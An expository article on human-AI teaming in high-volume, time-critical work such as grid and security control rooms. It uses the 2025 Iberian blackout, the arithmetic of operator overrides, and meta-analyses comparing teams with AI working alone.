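# Human-AI Teams in High-Volume, Time-Critical and Interconnected Operations

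## What is this work, and what does it mean to share it with AI?

Some jobs consist of watching a live system through a stream of data and acting before trouble spreads. Grid dispatchers, air traffic controllers, computer security analysts, nurses at remote patient monitors and military command staff all do this kind of work. In a human-AI team, at least one person, called the operator, shares the job with at least one AI system, and their combined work produces the decision.

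Machines have done parts of these jobs for decades. AI can now take on much more of the judgement, which raises the question of whether the operator still improves the result. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed the research with military command in mind. It concluded that people need to manage AI systems carefully but are bad at monitoring complex automation. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the tension between these two findings.

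### A morning in a grid control room

At about 10:30 on 28 April 2025, operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, saw the voltage on their network start to swing. Shortly after noon, rhythmic surges of power, called oscillations, began across the network. Spanish and French operators cut exports from Spain to France, connected extra lines and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, these steps calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

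Red Eléctrica then asked for help. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), Portugal agreed to take less power, but not before 12:45, and the quickest thermal power plant needed about 90 minutes to warm up. At 12:32:00 the voltage was still within limits and the oscillations had gone. The blackout followed in under a minute and a half. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official investigation by Europe's grid operators and regulators, places the first major loss of generation, near Granada, at 12:32:57. Two larger losses followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:21 every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

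The case illustrates the work but does not test AI. EPRI, an American research institute, notes in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that the public reports do not document which decision-support tools the control room had. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants on the Spanish grid, paid for the review, so its remarks on the grid operator's conduct call for some caution.

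### Volume, speed and coupling

The morning shows three features that make such work hard, and each of them can be turned into a number.

Volume is the amount of checking required relative to the people available to do it. It equals the number of signals that call for judgement in an hour, multiplied by the minutes needed to check each one properly, divided by the operator-minutes on duty. For example, an imaginary security centre with ten analysts receives 600 alerts an hour, each needing two minutes. That is 1,200 minutes of checking for 600 available minutes, a volume of 2, so the analysts must either leave half the alerts unread or give each one half the time it needs. Raw data flow is a poorer measure because the operators' load depends on what software leaves for them to judge. Red Eléctrica's *Electricity Control Centres* gives a figure of around 240,000 data points "every moment"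 for the national control room, but software handles nearly all of them.

Speed is a matter of the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when action still works. Log files record both moments. The budget is compared with the time the response needs, from noticing the problem through deciding and acting until the action takes effect. A single emergency has several time budgets because some remedies take longer than others. After the first major loss of generation, the Spanish operators had 24 seconds before the last links to their neighbours opened. A power plant with a 90-minute warm-up had to get the call by about 11:00 to help at 12:33. Counting from the first voltage swings at 10:30, the budget for that remedy was roughly half an hour, and it had run out an hour before the oscillations that prompted the call.

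Coupling is the degree to which an action or failure in one part of a system causes changes in others. One way to measure it is to count how many other components change state, or leave their safe range, within a fixed time after a single event. Where the effects are gradual, a better measure is sensitivity, such as the change in voltage at one point for each megawatt switched at another. The remedy for the oscillations is a clear example of coupling, because cutting exports leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Each loss of generation similarly contributed to the next, at 355, then 727, then 928 megawatts. Coupling also has boundaries, and ENTSO-E found that a small area of southern France lost power very briefly while the rest of the European system was not disturbed.

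The three features make one another worse. Spanish operators manually switch shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, they had to disconnect some. They had no time to reconnect them when it rose again, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, including 17 reactors switched out, five lines switched in and two changes to direct-current links within ten minutes. The software that checks whether a grid could survive its next fault typically reruns every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who act faster than that are relying on out-of-date results. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) anticipated this difficulty. It explains that as a grid nears its limits, decisions become more numerous and more interdependent, and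 a fix has to work over the following hours as well as immediately.

### What the operator has to know, and what the machine can take over

Researchers use the term situation awareness for an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the three levels that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995: perception, comprehension and projection. In the Spanish case, perception means seeing that the voltage is rising. Comprehension means recognising that lightly loaded lines are causing the rise, and projection means foreseeing that generators will soon disconnect to protect themselves. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at another, for example by reading every number correctly but having no idea how the numbers will change.

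Awareness of a problem also does not guarantee action. On recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI, the grid's operators discuss a shortage of plants that control voltage in the south and mention the market's ranking of plants by price as an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they believed they had the authority to go outside the ranking.

Most of this work already runs under supervisory control, in which a machine makes the moment-to-moment adjustments while a person sets the goals, watches for anything abnormal, diagnoses it and steps in. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, traces the phrase to a 1934 study of how workers on a production team divided their tasks. The Spanish grid mixed supervisory with manual control. Its emergency scheme cut off customers automatically, but someone had to switch the reactors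 by hand. The automatic scheme could not stop a collapse caused by too much voltage.

"Automated" is too coarse a word for these systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages at which a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a grid control room, these would be collecting the voltage readings, working out which fault would be dangerous, picking the reactor to connect and connecting it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can gather and analyse everything by itself and still leave every choice to a person. The paper makes these distinctions because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

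Critics have called such scales unscientific, objecting that no real job fits a fixed level and that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders, including Endsley, reply that levels can shift from minute to minute, and that without them nobody can say what "semi-autonomous" means. Experiments give the defenders some support, because the stage that a machine takes over affects the operator. The National Academies committee interprets the experiments as showing that help with gathering and integrating information is the most useful and the least likely to leave people "out of the loop", meaning too poorly informed to step in when the machine fails. Automation that runs a whole function from data to action carries the greatest risk of leaving them out of the loop.

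The level of automation can be changed during a shift by the system (adaptive automation) or by the operator (adaptable automation). The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is adaptive: it takes the controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into terrain. It has saved several lives, but it may also make pilots complacent. Adaptable automation seems to give operators better awareness and more trust, but they may be too busy to change the level when it would help most.

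### Five ways to divide the work

Stages and levels can be combined in many ways, but in practice five divisions of labour cover most of them. Three of the examples below are experiments catalogued in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026). The other two, on isolating a laptop and closing alerts, are invented.

- The AI advises, and the operator works out the answer with the advice as one input. In a simulated flight emergency, two people fly the aircraft while an AI suggests alternative airports.
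- The AI proposes a finished action and the operator approves or rejects it. In a cybersecurity game, an AI recommends a filter rule, which the player can accept or replace with another.
- The AI acts unless the operator vetoes it. A security system announces that it will cut an infected laptop off the network in 60 seconds, and does so if nobody cancels.
- The AI handles routine cases and passes on the rest, an arrangement that depends on good routing. A system closes the alerts it recognises as harmless and sends the unfamiliar ones to an analyst.
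- The operator and the AI each control part of the work. In a simulated rescue, a robot clears rubble while a person assesses and treats the victims.

These arrangements can be told apart by what happens when the operator does nothing. Under advice or approval, nothing happens, and the time left to act runs down. Under a veto, the action goes ahead. Under routing, the AI settles its share of the cases without the operator seeing them, while the cases it passes on pile up. Under split control, only the AI's part of the job continues.

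It matters what a system does when the operator doesn't respond, because people in these jobs are often late or looking elsewhere. A 60-second veto window is little use to an operator who needs three minutes to understand the case, and on most days the AI in such a system is effectively acting alone. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies committee listed time among the conditions for meaningful human control, along with freedom of choice, the power to affect what the system does, enough understanding of the situation and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An approval screen also fails that standard if the operator has no basis for deciding whether to approve. The committee nevertheless accepts that in some settings, such as cybersecurity, an AI may have to carry out the action itself because there is no time for anything else.

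### Augmentation and synergy

Whether any of these arrangements succeeds depends on what the team is compared with. Augmentation means the team does better than the operator would without AI. Synergy means the team does better than either the operator or the AI alone. The scores below are made up and count correct decisions on the same 100 incidents.

| Control room | Operator alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
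|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 80 | yes | no |
| B | 70 | 85 | 90 | yes | yes |
| C | 85 | 70 | 80 | no | no |

Room A is the case to watch for, because its manager can truthfully report that AI raised the score from 70 to 80, even though the same AI would have scored 85 alone. This is augmentation without synergy, since the team does better than the operators alone but worse than the AI alone. When the AI is the stronger party, operators can improve a great deal by using its answers and still score below it because they override it when it is right. If the operators in Room A correct two of the AI's mistakes but overturn seven of its correct decisions, the score falls from 85 to 80. In Room C, the weaker AI makes good operators perform worse, which can happen through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against other available evidence.

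A trial that compares operators with and without an AI tool can therefore show only augmentation. Testing for synergy also requires running the AI alone on the same incidents and scoring it in the same way. The National Academies committee made synergy its standard, requiring an effective team to outperform either member alone, and warned that people tend to assume this result. It judged that a team will achieve this only if the operators can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and exert control in time. These four conditions are expert opinion rather than findings from a measured comparison of teams with AI alone. They also date from 2022, when the committee expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. Lou and colleagues cite an estimate that the capabilities of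 AI agents have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and each doubling raises the AI-alone performance that a team must beat. The committee's finding about human monitors holds up better because it rests on some thirty years of research on people.

### Teammate or tool

Some researchers go further and call the AI a teammate. The National Academies committee defines a team member as anything that takes on a role and works interdependently with the others. A search dog therefore qualifies, but a helmet or a map does not, however much a soldier relies on it, because it has no such role. On this view, calling the AI a teammate directs designers towards things that tools do not need, such as coordination and mutual back-up. It does not imply that the AI is like a human or that team members have equal authority or responsibility. Lou and colleagues add that people who see an AI agent as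 a static tool leave much of its ability unused.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a "teammate" because he thinks the word overstates what designers can deliver and may deceive the people who rely on the system. He prefers terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and that people stay in control. The committee granted that the AI of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate but kept the word as a goal. The two sides disagree more about how the word affects designers and users than about the machines, and experiments could test that effect.

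The loose use of "human-AI team" is a more practical problem for readers of the research. Hughes and Habli examined 54 experiments on such teams and found at least five distinct kinds, under definitions that do not reliably separate a teammate from a tool. In 34 of the experiments, the team was one person and one AI. Games were the most common setting, and no experiment combined several people with several AI systems, as a busy control room probably would. A result from a cooking game may apply poorly to a night shift in a security centre, even when both papers have "human-AI team" in the title. It is safer to compare how the two settings divide the work, how much work there is, how much time is available and how closely tasks are connected before applying a finding from one to the other.

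## When can a person and an AI together beat the AI alone?

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on how people use algorithmic advice, points out that if an operator can improve just by copying a more accurate AI, it is hard to see why a person should take part, except for legal and ethical reasons. To justify the role, the operator has to correct some of the AI's mistakes without changing too many of its correct answers, and how many is too many depends on how accurate the AI is.

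### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI decides whether to cut suspicious laptops off a company's network, and an operator reviews each decision and can reverse it. The AI is right with probability *a*. The operator corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

where the first term is the correct answers that survive review and the second is the errors that the operator repairs. The AI alone scores *a*, so the team beats it only if

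(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

An operator who corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly reverses one correct answer in fifty (*f* = 0.02) would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.6%. In 1,000 cases, the AI would make 50 errors, of which the operator would correct 25. The operator would also wrongly reverse 19 of the 950 correct answers, leaving a net gain of six cases.

If the AI is instead right 99% of the time, only ten of its 1,000 answers are wrong. The operator repairs five of them but spoils about 20 of the 990 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 0.99 to about 0.975. The operator is as skilled as before but now makes the result worse, because there are fewer errors to repair and slightly more correct answers to spoil. The operator breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *a* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), or about 0.962 in this case. To improve on the 99% AI, the operator would have to cut wrong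 overrides to less than about one in 200 correct answers. Even that may not be enough, because a better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower *c*.

The left side of the condition is the proportion of all cases in which an override is right, and the right side is the proportion in which it is wrong. In a two-way choice, the team therefore beats the AI when more than half of the overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is the stronger party and the team keeps every answer on which operator and AI agree. If the operator is the stronger party, the AI has to change the operator's mind for the better more often than for the worse.

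A control room can therefore test itself by auditing only the overrides, which are far fewer than the decisions. But it can be hard to find out what would have happened without an override. An analyst who releases a quarantined laptop will eventually learn whether it was infected, but a grid dispatcher who rejects a switching action may never know whether it would have worked.

Counts from medical experiments published by Campagner and colleagues show why *c* alone is a poor guide. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected about 66% of a simulated AI's errors, while endoscopists judging bowel lesions corrected only about 42% of a real AI's errors. Yet only the endoscopists' team beat its AI, because the radiologists overturned 20% of the AI's correct answers and the endoscopists about 5%. Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like the radiologists' to a "dominance trap", in which a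 strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee-scan counts fit that explanation badly, because the radiologists seem to have stuck to their own answers rather than deferred to the AI. They nearly always kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, but they also kept a wrong first answer in 238 of the 284 cases where the AI was right.

### Unequal mistakes

So far we have counted every mistake equally. With the 99% AI, the operator makes about four wrong overrides for every AI error they correct (19.8 against 5 in 1,000 cases). The operator still reduces total harm if an uncorrected AI error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override. This is plausible if the AI's errors are missed break-ins and the operator's wrong overrides only take a healthy laptop offline for an hour.

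The opposite ratio is also possible. If the operator's wrong overrides typically release machines that the AI had correctly isolated, each override may do as much harm as an attack. A single figure for *f* does not show this difference, so it makes sense to record wrong overrides separately for each direction.

### The condition for routing

Under routing, the team beats the AI if the operator is more accurate than the AI would have been on the cases passed on, regardless of which is more accurate overall. The team's gain in accuracy is the share of cases passed on, *r*, multiplied by the difference between the operator's accuracy and the AI's accuracy on those cases.

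For example, an AI might be right 95% of the time and an operator 85%. The AI hands the operator the 10% of cases it finds hardest, where it would be right only 60% of the time. If the operator gets 75% of these right, the team's accuracy rises 1.5 percentage points above the AI's, to 96.5%, even though the operator is much less accurate overall. If the operator gets only 55% right, the team's accuracy falls half a point below the AI's. Both results assume that the operator has time to deal with every case properly.

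Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and paid online participants on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided participants scored 28.4%, so handing those questions to the participants would have lowered the score.

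The model was wrong and the participants right on 8.9% of questions in the main test, so a perfect router, which would send exactly those questions to the participants, could have gained almost nine points. Routing by confidence gained 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Professionals in their own control room might well do better than these participants, but they would still need a router that could find the cases they would get right and the model would get wrong.

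### What the operator can add

The operator can correct the AI only if the two sometimes disagree for a good reason. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) identifies two sources of useful disagreement.

One is information asymmetry, where one party has evidence the other lacks. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, an AI reading only voltages and power flows would have had no information that Portugal could not help until 12:45, and might have planned for that help to arrive sooner. The machine can also have the extra evidence, as when a car's laser sensors detect an obstacle the driver cannot see.

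The other source is capability asymmetry, where both parties have the same evidence but process it differently. People can learn a new pattern from a few examples, while AI can process far more data and detect smaller variations. In a security centre, an AI might notice that one account's log-ins have drifted by a few minutes a day over a month. An analyst looking at the same records might recognise a trick they had seen once before, in an attack too recent to be in the AI's training data. Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment and report synergy from both. In one experiment, they showed participants photographs of houses that they had withheld from a price-predicting AI.

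An operator's private information will probably remain an advantage for longer than the operator's skill. A more capable AI can catch up with the skill, but it cannot use a phone call that nobody has recorded. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point using a mathematical model in which the operator and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of evidence. As long as the AI has access to the same sources, the share of its information that the operator already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves. By this reasoning, giving the AI a new data feed may do more to make the operator's private knowledge redundant than making the AI more capable.

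When an operator and an AI share evidence, the operator can also mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation, an error the paper calls correlation neglect. Suppose an operator who starts at even odds sees a burst of failed log-ins and puts the odds of an attack at three to one. The AI reads the same log-ins and also reports three to one. If the operator treats the AI's report as independent, they multiply the two odds to get nine to one, and their confidence rises from 75% to 90% without any new evidence.

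Someone who combined the two opinions perfectly could never be worse off for hearing the AI's. With double counting, the outcome in the model depends on the overlap:

- With little overlap, the operator benefits from the AI at first, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the operator worse, a stronger one produces synergy, and a stronger one still does better alone.
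- With heavy overlap, there is no stage at which the assisted operator is the best choice. The work should pass straight from the operator to the AI.

In all three cases, AI alone eventually outperforms a person and an AI together, but only if people never get better at using AI. Training operators to ask what factors went into an AI's recommendation would delay the point at which AI alone does better.

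Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that training an AI to be strongest where operators are weakest can backfire. In their model, people ignore the AI when they feel sure of themselves, but they notice whether it agrees with them. If it contradicts them in 30% of these confident cases, they will follow its advice only 70% of the time when they are unsure. The paper proposes using two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be accurate where they are not. This raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, though the evaluation simulated how people respond to advice. A drawback for safety-critical work is that a model trained to agree with confident operators will tend to confirm their mistakes.

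### Errors in common

Choosing well between the person's answer and the AI's can't help when both are wrong. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 imaginary decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15. Both are wrong on five, so a team that always picked the better answer would make five errors, eight fewer than the AI alone. If both had been wrong on 12, the same team would have made only one fewer error than the AI.

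The general formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use in their analysis, starts from the two error rates, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the correlation between the errors, *ρ*. The chance that both are wrong is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

For an AI that errs in 5% of cases and an operator who errs in 15%, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Largest possible gain over the AI |
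|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% of cases | 4.25 points |
| 0.25 | 2.70% | 2.30 points |
| 0.5 | 4.64% | 0.36 points |

In the bottom row, the operator could correct at most about 7% of the AI's errors, even with perfect judgement about when to step in. By the override condition, wrongly reversing as few as four correct answers in 1,000 would cancel the gain. Guo and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that above a certain correlation no rule for combining two answers and two confidence ratings can beat the better party. Their simple formula for that threshold holds only when both parties are barely better than a coin toss, so it is of little use for a control room.

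Shared errors in a two-way choice are also hard to notice, because both parties give the same wrong answer and no disagreement prompts a second look. Such errors can easily arise, for instance when the operator and the AI rely on the same faulty sensor or out-of-date grid calculation. When there are more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong and still disagree, and discussion can sometimes lead them to the right answer. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no cancer, and comparing their reasons leads them to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

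### Reasoning, memory and attention

Formulas like these describe when a team beats the AI alone but are little help in designing one. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a design framework based on research into what makes groups of people collectively intelligent. It divides a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and adds "meta-coordination", the rules about who decides what and when to escalate a case. Reasoning, memory and attention each suggest an experiment, though the paper does not set any out.

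| Function | The AI's part | People's part | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Track goals, suggest alternatives, flag inconsistencies | Supply context, weigh values, question the AI | Train half the operators to question recommendations and compare *c* and *f* |
| Memory | Retrieve past incidents, keep track of who knows what | Supply unwritten know-how, check that retrieved facts are correct and current | Turn retrieval on and off and count repeated mistakes |
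| Attention | Scan continuously and rank what needs a look | Handle ambiguous and unfamiliar signals | Replay recorded shifts and compare hazards found by the team and by the AI alone |

The framework's most useful prediction is that whether people, AI or a team does best depends on the kind of task. Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains from teams in complex, uncertain work where people and AI make different errors. They expect AI alone to do best in highly structured tasks, and people to keep an advantage in open-ended strategic ones. Researchers could measure how much the errors of people and AI overlap before forming any teams, then check whether that overlap predicts which teams succeed.

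Some of the other claims are harder to test. The advice to give each party the functions it does best is circular unless somebody has first measured what each does best, and those measurements go out of date. The claim that people are better at spotting unfamiliar anomalies compares them with particular AI systems, and it might not hold for a newer one. The claim that people must keep ethical authority, because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm, is about who may legitimately decide, so no accuracy score could refute it.

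The evidence is limited, as Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, and much of it comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teaming, reports that situation awareness and team performance are closely linked in emergency-response simulations. This fits the framework's emphasis on attention, but it does not show that better awareness improved performance or that the teams outperformed the AI alone.

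Anita Williams Woolley, one of the paper's co-authors, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that organisations often frame the issue as humans versus AI, when they would do better to ask how to design teams. Yet the framework defines success as beating both people alone and AI alone, so its users still have to compare the team with each.

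### Synergy as evidence of reliability

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that the Gonzalez framework is neither formal nor prescriptive. Its larger objection is to treating synergy, which it calls complementarity, as the gold standard for human-AI work. Synergy is a relative measure, so a poor operator and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. It can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so an operator cannot use it to decide whom to believe in the case at hand. Reporting only that a team achieved synergy also leaves out how large the gain was and what it took to achieve.

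Their alternative comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gets things right. A patient or regulator deciding whether to accept a team's output should ask whether the team's way of working is reliable. A record of synergy is good evidence of reliability because it indicates that the operator and the AI catch each other's mistakes. Other evidence includes testing under realistic conditions, sound professional standards, training, monitoring and control over software updates.

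On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. An operator who defers to a perfect AI is part of a perfectly reliable process, even though no team can beat that AI. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a busy forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Working together improves accuracy slightly, but every extra check takes up the examiner's time and lengthens the court's backlog. The laboratory welcomes the improvement when it takes little extra time and otherwise relies on peer review, proficiency tests and strict limits on when to use the tool.

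To make the trade-off explicit, the paper proposes that an institution state the smallest gain it will accept per unit of resources spent. The operator who raised accuracy from 0.95 to 0.956 added six correct decisions in 1,000. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 33 hours, or five and a half hours per additional correct decision. Most hospitals would spend that long to prevent a death, but few companies would do so to catch a junk email.

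Ferrario and colleagues conclude that regulators should not make synergy a legal requirement, since organisations would then optimise a narrow score and neglect everything else that makes a process dependable. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but an organisation could also use it to justify keeping a human reviewer for appearances. Good training records and documentation can make a team look reliable without showing that the operator improves its decisions. Whether to trust a team's output and whether to include the operator are separate questions, and only the second requires a comparison with the AI alone. For example, a regulator might reasonably accept a process that is right 97.5% of the time, even though the AI would have been right 99% of the time without the operator.

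## What do experiments comparing teams with AI alone find?

Testing for synergy requires scoring the AI alone on the same task as the team, but only a minority of experiments on AI assistance do this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered the experiments that did, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Many had several conditions, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 measurements, known as effect sizes.

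### The average result

On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.64 means the teams scored 6.4 points above people alone, and a *g* of −0.23 means they scored 2.3 points below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Dividing by the standard deviation lets reviewers pool experiments that measured different things, but the result doesn't show how much a difference matters in practice. A loss of 2.3 points matters far more in reading scans than in sorting hotel reviews.

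The negative result held when Vaccaro and colleagues removed any single paper, and they found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results. They did find signs of it for augmentation, so the 0.64 estimate is probably too high.

The results also varied widely. Only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results came from sampling error (the luck of which participants took part), and the rest reflected real differences between experiments. Some teams beat both the human and the AI working alone, so the average is a poor guide to how a team in any one control room would perform.

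*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis on a much larger body of work, including several more years of research on human-AI teams. AI agents found the papers, extracted the numbers and pooled them, with little human involvement. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, teams again beat people alone on average (*g* = 0.53). Where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse on average than whichever of the human or AI performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

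### Which tasks, and which partner is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that separated the successes from the failures, and two stood out.

One factor was the type of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true average of zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Most control-room work involves choosing, such as whether to isolate a laptop or whether to connect a reactor now or wait. Drafting a plan to restore power after a blackout would count as creation.

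Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that teams do better on creation tasks because the work divides naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments divided the task between them in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

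The other feature was which party was stronger alone. If it was the person, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). If it was the AI, the team fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates both outcomes, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
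| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people mostly keep their own answers and accept some of the AI's corrections, so the team would always do moderately better than the person alone. That would be enough for synergy when the person was already better than the AI, but not when the AI was far better. The results fit this explanation at least as well. The reviewers of hotel comments gained 14 points from the AI and the bird classifiers only nine, but only the bird classifiers beat the AI. Across the whole collection, people also gained more over their unaided scores when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74).

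On either explanation, the outlook for teams worsens as AI improves, because more tasks move into the group where the AI is stronger.

### Learning when to rely on the AI

Designers often try to help people by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these aids had no chance to work in the experiments because participants never found out whether the AI had been right.

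They went back to all 74 papers and recorded how each study was set up. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and it did not reveal the correct answers. Only ten studies told participants the outcome after each case. Splitting the results by this feature gives a different picture:

| Condition | *g* against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
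| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the harm in the third row. Explanations that nobody can check against the outcome seem to make teams perform worse, perhaps because they make wrong answers more convincing. The benefit in the last row is much less certain, because it comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the pattern stayed the same when the reanalysis adjusted for the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

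Three of the studies published enough data to follow participants from case to case. When people had informative signals, they gradually came to rely more on an AI that was outperforming them. This can bring their performance up to the AI's level, but to exceed it, they also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

How much of this operators can learn at work depends on how often they find out whether they or the AI was right, which happens more in a security centre than in a grid control room. According to the reanalysis, late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and both are common in ordinary operations.

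### Independent answers instead of advice

Another approach is to stop giving people the AI's advice. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without help from the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with the usual one, in which the AI advises and a person decides. It used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and news headlines. The researchers assembled the trees afterwards by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had judged the same cases unaided, so none of these people had actually worked as part of a tree.

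The tree was more accurate than the advised person in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The difference came from the roughly one-third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed. In those cases, advised people accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but wrong advice was less common. The second person in the tree, who had no first answer to defend, reached the same answer as the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but went against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

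Those averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone, which the headline result leaves out. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which the AI was right and the person disagreed, and 13 in which the AI was wrong and the person disagreed:

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
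| The advised person | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| The second person in the tree | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On average, then, the tree makes up for what advised people lose and performs about as well as the AI. It narrowed the gap on datasets where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, and extended their lead on datasets where they had done better.

It is possible to work out when the tree should win. In a two-way choice, it departs from the AI's answer only if both people independently choose the opposite one. Let each person be right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*. If their errors are unrelated, the tree beats the AI when

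*p*²(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)²*a*

The left side is the chance that both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the right side is the chance that both are wrong and the AI is right. This is the override condition from the previous section, except that two people must agree to override the AI. Two people who are each right 80% of the time could improve on an AI that is right up to about 94% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, that limit falls to about 84%.

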